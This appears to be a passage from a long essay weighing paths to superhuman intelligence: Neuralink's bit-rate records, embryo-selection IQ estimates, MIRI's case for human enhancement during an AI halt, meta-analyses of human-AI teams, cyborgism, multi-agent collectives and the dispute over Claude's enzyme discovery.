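Researchers usually measure cursor control with a grid task, in which the user selects one square out of *N*. The score in bits per second is log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct choices − wrong choices) ÷ seconds. On a grid of about a thousand squares, each correct choice is worth ten bits, so a score of 10 means one correct choice per second. Neuralink (2024) reported that Arbaugh scored 4.6 in his first research session and later 8.0. In October 2026 the company announced that one participant had reached a record 11.32. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд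 мозга. Neuralink заявила*, explains that Neuralink had trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, and that some users now need ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, Neuralink's engineers could score about 10 bits per second with an ordinary mouse, so the implant now performs roughly as well as a mouse.

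Other implants decode language. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes one that lets users type about 22 words a minute. English text carries roughly one bit per character, so this is about 2 bits per second. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that a patient used a speech implant independently every day for two years.

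These devices do a great deal for people who cannot move or speak, but they are small steps towards Musk's larger goal. Neuralink's record has risen by a factor of 1.4 since May 2024, and it would have to rise by a further factor of about 88,000 to reach a megabit per second. According to 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), Musk concedes that present devices fall far short of the link he has in mind.

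### Ten bits per second

Better electrodes may not help much, because the hardware can already carry more than people seem able to send. Paradromics (2026), a competitor of Neuralink, measured over 200 bits per second through its implants in two sheep, nine to ten months after surgery. The company played sounds to the sheep and worked out from their brain activity which sounds they heard. The sheep only had to listen, whereas a person controlling a machine has to decide what to send.

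Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, collected measurements of how fast people process information in tasks from typing to memorising, and found that the rate is usually around 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. In typing, the choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but how hard the key is pressed does not. An expert typist who manages 120 words a minute makes about ten keystrokes a second, which at one bit per character gives about 10 bits per second.

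Researchers dispute the figure. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts speech at about 39 bits per second across 17 languages and reading at 28 to 45. But the senses take in about a billion bits per second, so on any of these estimates the brain discards nearly everything before it acts. The difference between 10 and 100 bits per second hardly matters next to a machine that exchanges trillions. Zheng and Meister suggested, half in jest, that a Neuralink with a huge number of channels might eventually let someone communicate as fast as they could over the phone.

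A faster link also speeds up only the communication part of the work. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up a step that takes a share *p* of the total time can make the whole task at most 1/(1 − *p*) times faster. A mathematician who spends a tenth of the day writing things down would work 11 per cent faster with an instantaneous link. Licklider spent 85 per cent of his time on preparation and would have worked almost seven times faster without it, but software now does much of that preparation without an implant.

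Musk could reply that putting thoughts into words is part of thinking, and that a link that bypassed words would save that effort too. Such a link would have to read a concept before the brain turned it into speech or movement. Neuralink's electrodes sit in the motor cortex, where most of that conversion has already happened, and nobody has shown that two brains store a concept in a form that either could read from the other.

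Another reply is that an interface could add processing as well as output. Musk calls phones and laptops a "tertiary" layer of the mind, on top of the drives people share with reptiles and the cortex that plans how to satisfy them. Kurzweil's cloud neocortex would be a similar layer, connected much more closely to the brain. Some evidence suggests that a device can assist a mental operation from inside the brain. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus, a region that forms memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there. They then stimulated it with patterns modelled on each patient's own successful memories, and short-term recall improved by about a third. Many of these patients had poor memories, and helping them remember better is much less than giving a healthy person a new ability.

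Writing signals into the brain is generally harder than reading them out. Neuralink's Blindsight device would write signals by stimulating the visual cortex of blind people so that they see spots of light. As of 3 December 2026, the company had not implanted one in a person, though Musk said the first implant was imminent, according to *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026).

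If engineers managed to add a powerful extra layer, the machine part would do nearly all the thinking, which is the problem de Garis raises with his Cyborgists. Musk partly accepts this, and suggests that people might remain useful as a "source of will". A person in that role would depend entirely on the machine to pursue the right purpose, so the merged mind would still have the alignment problem. A faster channel would let people give an AI more detailed instructions but would not show whether the AI was following them.

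### Choosing among embryos

Genetic enhancement acts before the brain forms, so it avoids the difficulty of connecting anything to a finished one. The method closest to ordinary medicine is embryo selection. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) have a laboratory read the DNA of each embryo, and choose the one with the best genetic prediction for a trait. Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain is

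gain = *i*(*n*) × *r* × *s*

where *i*(*n*) is the expected value of the highest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, *r* is the predictor's accuracy among siblings (the correlation between predicted and true genetic values), and *s* is the standard deviation of those genetic values among siblings.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom worked out what this implies for intelligence in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, or a variance of 225. If genes with additive effects account for half of that variance, and the genetic variance among siblings is about half that of the whole population, then *s* is the square root of 225 × ½ × ½, or 7.5 points. For ten embryos, *i* is 1.54, so selection with a perfect predictor would gain 1.54 × 1 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. For a hundred embryos, *i* rises only to 2.51 and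 the gain to 18.8 points.

Real predictors are far from perfect. Geneticists build them by comparing the DNA of very large numbers of people with their test scores or years of schooling, then adding up thousands of tiny effects. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that using the predictors of the time to choose the best of ten embryos would gain about 2.5 IQ points. In 2025 Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, reported that its predictor had a correlation of roughly 0.4 with cognitive ability, one of the highest so far, and that most of this held up in comparisons between siblings. Dividing 0.4 by 0.71, the square root of the genetic share of the variance, gives an *r* of about 0.57. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then gain about 6.6 points (1.54 × 0.57 × 7.5).

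In practice the gain would usually be smaller. Many couples get fewer than ten usable embryos, the chosen embryo may not lead to a birth, and the scores are less accurate for people without European ancestry. Herasight also has a commercial interest in reporting a high number. A recent meta-analysis by Florence Oxley and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.25 for published scores, which would give a gain of about 4 points.

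A gain of six or seven IQ points makes little difference to any one child's chance of solving a hard scientific problem, but it has a larger effect on the number of exceptional people. On a normal curve, about 3 people in 100,000 have an IQ above 160. Raising the average by 6.6 points would increase that to between 12 and 18. But it would still take hundreds of thousands of selected births to add a few dozen such people, and their intelligence would all be within the range of people alive today.

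Shulman and Bostrom also considered iterated embryo selection, which could go beyond that range. Researchers would derive stem cells from the best embryo, turn them into eggs or sperm, combine these with sex cells from other selected embryos, and select again among the resulting embryos. Each round might take months instead of a human generation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might raise IQ by up to 65 points, and ten rounds by up to 130.

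Several of the steps are unproven. Biologists have bred healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has done this in humans. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University made human eggs by a different method, placing the nuclei of skin cells in donor eggs, and the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Cells would also have to stay healthy through many rounds in the laboratory. A predictor that works for ordinary people might fail for combinations of genes that no living person has, so the estimates of 65 and 130 points are extrapolations beyond the available data.

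With any form of embryo selection, the child also has to grow up first. A baby conceived in December 2026 will turn twenty in 2047, eighteen years after Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, and most scientists are older than twenty when they make their first real contribution. In December 2023 GeneSmith and kman, two writers on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, proposed avoiding the wait by editing hundreds of genetic variants in the brain cells of living adults. Nobody can yet deliver so many edits to enough neurons, and some of the variants may matter only while the brain is developing.

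### Why MIRI turned to enhancement

With delays this long, hardly anyone on LessWrong expects enhancement to beat AI in an open race. Its supporters there mostly want governments to stop the race, and then use the time to raise people clever enough to solve alignment.

MIRI reached this position after losing confidence in its own research. In January 2024 it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would focus on persuading governments and the public to halt development of more capable AI. Yudkowsky had already called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He would consider an exception only for AIs trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, the science that enhancement needs. He and Soares again asked for an international halt in their 2025 book, and treated human enhancement as one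 of the more hopeful ways to use the time a halt would provide.

In 2008, Yudkowsky objected to waiting for enhanced humans because AI might arrive first. A lasting halt to AI development would remove that objection. He also no longer thought that people of present ability were likely to solve alignment before someone built a superintelligence.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who now works on enhancement, published a longer defence, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, in November 2025 under the name tsvibt. He says that Yudkowsky sees enhancement as the main way out, or one of the main ways, once somebody has secured a delay. Benson-Tilsen's own case starts with the reversal test, which Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to expose bias towards the status quo. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the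 present level were exactly the best one. He concludes that more intelligence would probably reduce the risk, though he admits that this is not really a proof.

The first step is open to challenge. If AI is as dangerous as he believes, a less intelligent humanity might take much longer to build it and so survive longer.

His argument from the difficulty of good outcomes does not have this problem. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but healing the patient takes detailed knowledge of where to cut and what to do next. He argues that building an AI that causes havoc is likewise easier than building one that does good. People who don't mind havoc can also learn by trial and error for as long as their failures stay small. Safety researchers may get only one attempt, so they have to work out the answer in advance, and he thinks this gives them more to gain from extra intelligence. How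 persuasive this is depends on whether they really get only one attempt at alignment. Researchers who expect weaker systems to give useful warnings will see less need for extra intelligence.

### Objections and replies

The most direct objection is that some of the enhanced people will build AI. Benson-Tilsen accepts this, but he argues that if society steers its most gifted people into dangerous work, that is itself a hard problem that needs more brainpower. He also argues that much cleverer researchers would understand sooner what they were building and be more likely to stop. If many people who were plainly more able than today's AI developers warned against the work, the developers would find it harder to continue. He also thinks the world would have less reason to risk building AI if human geniuses were curing diseases.

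These replies depend on clever people coming to share Benson-Tilsen's view of the danger. Today's leading researchers have not done so, and he grants that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs. If enhanced people divided between building AI and making it safe in the same proportions as now, both kinds of work would speed up, and the outcome could be better or worse. The halt matters so much to the plan partly because, while it lasted, the extra ability could go into alignment without also shortening the time available.

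A second worry is that enhancement might change people's values, or make them clever without making them wise. Benson-Tilsen replies that judgement and wisdom are also difficult mental tasks, and that good values depend partly on understanding. That is plausible, but it does not show that better reasoning makes people kinder. The risk also varies with the method. A child chosen from ten embryos is one the parents could have had by chance, while ten rounds of selection or heavy modification of the brain would produce someone with no precedent.

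Another concern is inequality, which was behind Vinge's fear of a sinister elite. Benson-Tilsen agrees that a technology that empowers only a few people is dangerous, because they could escape everyone else's control. But he argues that widely available enhancement would have the opposite effect, because it would strengthen the majority that does not want anyone to build superintelligence. Enhancement is not yet widely available. Parents have to pay for both IVF and the screening, and the companies that offer the best predictors charge thousands of dollars or more.

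The hardest objection to answer is that enhancement is too slow. Benson-Tilsen lists convincing nearly everyone not to build AGI for a hundred years among the things nobody knows how to do. Enhancing embryos would require a halt in AGI development of at least twenty years, and longer if each generation had to enhance the next one further. Supporters reply that the long wait is a reason to start now, that methods for adults might shorten it, and that the work is worth doing even if a halt is unlikely. People who think such a long halt is politically impossible tend to put their hopes in existing tools, including language models that help with alignment research.

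## The case for networks of people and machines

Working with a language model requires neither surgery nor a twenty-year wait for a child to grow up. People who expect superhuman intelligence to come from such teamwork often treat two claims as one. The partnership claim is that people working with machines will outdo machines working alone. The collective claim is that superhuman ability will belong to a society of minds, as in Vinge's network route, rather than to any single mind. A superhuman society of AI programs alone would confirm the collective claim even if people contributed nothing.

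### Chess teams after the engines improved

Chess is the longest-running test of the partnership claim. In June 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with a computer at each player's side. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had won 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The machines caught tactical mistakes for both men, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage. In 2005 a "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of people and chess engines. Grandmasters entered, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using several engines on three ordinary computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than the player's strength.

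The amateurs' skill was in deciding which positions the engines should examine more deeply, and which engine to trust when they disagreed. As engines improved, there was less of this work to do. Teams could still compete with unaided engines in 2014, but since neural networks made engines much stronger in the late 2010s, it has been hard to find any human contribution. In top-level correspondence chess, where players can consult engines for days over a move, nearly every game now ends in a draw.

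The interim Licklider predicted, in which people and computers together would do best, lasted perhaps fifteen or twenty years in chess. It may last longer elsewhere, because chess has fixed rules and one goal, so nobody needs a person to decide what counts as winning.

### What experiments on human-AI pairs have found

Researchers distinguish augmentation, in which a human with AI does better than the human alone, from synergy, in which the pair does better than either one alone. The case for partnership requires synergy, because if the AI would do better alone, adding a person makes the results worse.

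Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled the experiments available in October 2026. They had AI agents follow citations from one paper to the next, screen 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extract the numbers from the 420 that qualified. To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed, be in English and measure how well people did a task with and without generative AI. The researchers themselves checked samples of thirty papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

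They express each result as Hedges' *g*, which puts different kinds of score on a common scale:

*g* = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI beat people alone by *g* = 0.53, which includes a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, with *g* = −0.35.

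The second baseline is demanding. The higher of two measured scores is sometimes higher by luck, so part of the shortfall may be an artefact. Leaving out the most unusual experiments shrinks the shortfall to −0.20. But an earlier analysis found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies, mostly of older kinds of AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and found *g* = 0.64 against humans alone and −0.23 against the better of human or AI alone.

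The results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people alone with 55 per cent, and people advised by the AI with 69 per cent. When the task was to identify birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 alone and 90 with its advice. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. Across the whole 2024 collection, pairs did better than the human alone when the human was the stronger partner (*g* = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

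This weakens the partnership claim in the long run, because AI keeps overtaking people at more tasks. But in the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the job, whether compared with humans alone or with the better of the two working alone. Pairs also showed larger gains over humans alone when the AI gave explanations, though explanations had made no significant difference in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test in new experiments, because studies that divide the labour may differ from the rest in other ways.

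Short experiments may also understate what a long collaboration can do. Someone who uses a system for an hour has little time to learn where it fails, and the freestyle winners won because they had that kind of knowledge. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, which is only one way to work together. Studies that measure each partner alone also leave out tasks that neither could do without the other. But people who rely on AI for years may lose the skills they need to correct it, and the pooled results don't cover that either.

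### Cyborgism

In a February 2023 LessWrong post, Nicholas Kees and a researcher known as janus proposed a much closer partnership, which they called cyborgism, though it involves no implants. The user works with a base model, a language model trained to predict text but not yet turned into an assistant. It can continue almost any document in almost any voice. A program called Loom shows several continuations at once, and the user picks one, edits it and asks for more, building a tree of possible texts. Kees and janus hoped that, with practice, steering the model would feel like an extension of one's own thinking.

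They wanted alignment researchers to benefit from language models without handing the research to autonomous agents. The person would supply goals and judgement, and the model would supply varied output. They acknowledged that skill at working this way could also speed up work on more capable AI.

Few people have taken up cyborgism. Enthusiasts have built other versions of Loom, and people around janus have used such tools largely to explore the characters of different models. AI companies instead developed agents that complete whole tasks on their own, which is the outsourcing that cyborgism sought to avoid. Cyborgism has produced no major alignment result to match what autonomous agents have done in mathematics. But no one has compared skilled users with such agents under controlled conditions, so the idea remains closer to untested than refuted.

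### The global brain

The idea that superhuman intelligence will come from networks of people and machines had a detailed theory behind it long before language models. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has argued since the 1990s that people and computers on the internet are forming a "global brain". In 1996, he and Johan Bollen proposed that the Web should learn as a brain does. Connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons are active together. Similarly, a link on their Web would grow stronger whenever readers followed it. If many readers went from page A to B and then to C, the software would add a direct link from A to C.

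They tried these rules on a network of 150 common English nouns. Volunteers moved through it by repeatedly choosing the most closely related word from a list. The links were random at first but eventually connected words that people associate with each other. No volunteer planned this or could see the whole network.

Shared records also let people coordinate without anyone assigning tasks. Termites coordinate through what they build. One leaves a lump of mud, which prompts another to add to it. Biologists call this stigmergy. Wikipedia grows in a similar way when a reader notices a gap and fills it. People can also use records to build on the thoughts of strangers, including those who have died. Heylighen expected the whole system to solve problems that none of its members could solve alone.

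Links and records are good at storing knowledge and bringing it to the right person. In the original scheme, though, individual people still do most of the reasoning, and a link grows stronger when readers follow it, whether or not the page it leads to is true. AI companies have also trained language models on these records, so single systems now contain much of the knowledge the global brain was meant to hold, and they can work without the network's people.

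Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans interpreted those systems differently in *Science* in 2025, arguing that large models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a language model condenses a vast body of text so that people can draw on what others have learned. They consider it a mistake to picture the model as an agent with a mind that may one day surpass ours. Their view accounts for a model's summary of the law on a subject better than it accounts for the 3-SAT algorithm, which was not in any text for a model to condense.

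### A plural explosion, perhaps without people

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, arguing that the coming leap in intelligence will be "plural, social, and deeply entangled with its forebears (us!)". They argue partly from history. Language let each generation start from what the last one knew, and writing and law let institutions plan over longer periods than any member could. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy.

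They also draw on experiments with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, these steps often read like an argument among several people who question and correct one another. When the experimenters strengthened this conversational style, the models reasoned better. The style emerged when developers rewarded correct answers, although nobody had trained the models to argue with themselves.

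These experiments support the idea that reasoning benefits from disagreement. They are much weaker evidence that superhuman ability needs a society, because the entire debate took place inside one model, and a model that debates with itself is still a standalone AI.

An obvious objection to the broader argument is that a society of AI agents may contain no people. Evans and colleagues expect most of the minds involved to be non-biological, with eight billion humans among hundreds of billions or even trillions of agents. They insist that humans will stay in the loop, and compare the arrangement to a constitution in which each power checks the others. Such checks are a reason to want people in the system, but they don't show that people will remain necessary to it. A firm whose human staff slow it down will have a reason to do without them.

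In his 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler described a collective that could work either way, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or testing a chip design, with limited time and resources, and then stops. Developing new services is also a task, so AI can do more and more of it. Good's feedback loop then runs through the whole process of research and development, without any program having to rewrite itself. Once the services together can produce any new service someone needs, their combined ability is general and can become superhuman, although none of them pursues long-term goals of its own. People could ask several services for competing plans, have other services criticise them, and choose one.

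Critics such as Richard Ngo answered that customers would rather hand a whole project to one capable agent than assemble it from parts. Developments since 2019 have only partly matched Drexler's account. Companies sell AI as a service, and AI improves AI mainly through ordinary research and development, as he expected. But companies rely on a few very general models rather than the many specialised ones he described, and they increasingly sell agents that run long projects.

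### Do several agents beat one?

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, revives Drexler's idea in a form that depends less on planning. It proposes that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general alone. One agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, another analyse the trends, and a coordinator write the report. Such an arrangement would save money, because the most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs. People might also not notice general intelligence emerging this way, since there would be no single system to test.

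Tomašev and colleagues allow for people in the patchwork, but in a subordinate role. They would still count a system as a weaker kind of patchwork AGI if agents set the objectives and hired humans only for narrow expert jobs or physical work. Their starting point was that individual models had uneven skills and could not finish long tasks. Models' skills are still uneven, but the best models now often complete software work that would take a person a day or more, so there is less reason to expect a patchwork to reach general ability before a single model does.

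*Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a theoretical argument for many agents. Suppose a learner's error is proportional to *N*^(−1/*D*), where *N* is the number of examples and *D* is the number of dimensions in which the problem varies. Halving the error then takes 2^*D* times as many examples, or about a thousand times as many for a single learner facing a ten-dimensional problem. If a router could split the problem among specialists that each faced only three dimensions, eight times as many would be enough. But the calculation assumes that the router hardly ever makes a mistake and that the single learner never discovers the structure of the problem. Large neural networks owe much of their success to discovering structure, so the real advantage of specialists must be far smaller.

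*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of agent team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the same tools and instructions. In independent teams, the agents never communicated, and a program joined their outputs together. Centralised teams had a coordinator, decentralised teams debated as equals, and hybrid teams did both. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative difference from it for the best and worst kinds of team.

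| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using a team had an average effect of −0.3 per cent. The finance task is easy to divide, because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted an object by looking up the recipe and moving the materials. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though every agent could already see the inventory, and used much of its budget on messages. Teams also tended to do worse than a single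 agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, which suggests that better models will need less help on any given task.

These results are evidence against the idea that adding agents reliably adds intelligence. They are weaker evidence about very large collectives, because the teams had at most four agents, the models are now more than a year old, and the fixed budget removed a collective's simplest advantage, the ability to use far more computing power at once. Kim and colleagues also didn't test teams that included people.

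DeepMind's longer-range forecast, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), leaves the question open. It lists four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power, new kinds of algorithm, collectives of agents, and AI that improves AI. In this forecast, several may operate together. By its standard, a superintelligent system must outperform a collective of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

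Genewein and colleagues suggest that machine collectives might outgrow human ones. Copies of one model can exchange information quickly, and an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. But human groups gain both from working in parallel and from having members who know different things. Today's AI collectives benefit mostly from parallel work, and the researchers regard it as an open question how much a crowd of near-identical models can gain from diversity.

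They also consider using the partnership claim to define superintelligence, as the point at which a system does as well alone as with help from a large group of people. They don't adopt this definition, partly because the threshold might be much higher if people can keep amplifying themselves with AI, and partly because people would still have to say which results they wanted.

### Who found the enzymes?

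A discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a human-machine partnership from a machine collective. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how copies of Claude searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Ordinary software sorts such data by features specified in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody expected. A human expert can notice them but cannot read that much data. The agents found a new family of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits next to a row of repeated DNA units, a pattern reminiscent of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes.

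Roughly 950 agents took part, according to The News International's *Anthropic reveals how Claude AI helped discover novel CRISPR-like enzyme* (2026). Their session records show that Claude noticed the strange repeats by reading the DNA directly. Anthropic's scientists had chosen the broad class of enzymes to search and set up the agents' system. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with an autonomous discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists", but also describes the laboratory's method as one "in which agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process".

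The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) then reported a rival claim. An expert at the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. Two weeks after the announcement, Hunt (2026) was still covering the dispute in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

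If Anthropic's account is complete, the scientists chose where to search and the agents made the discovery. If any of the Copenhagen team's work had reached the agents, human judgement would also have helped to steer them, and the case would count as a partnership. The session records can show which agent first remarked on the repeats, but to settle the question an outsider would also need to know what material Claude had learned from and every instruction the scientists gave, including those from any earlier searches that failed. Even then, whether 950 copies of one model are a collective or a single mind working in many places would depend on how those terms are defined.
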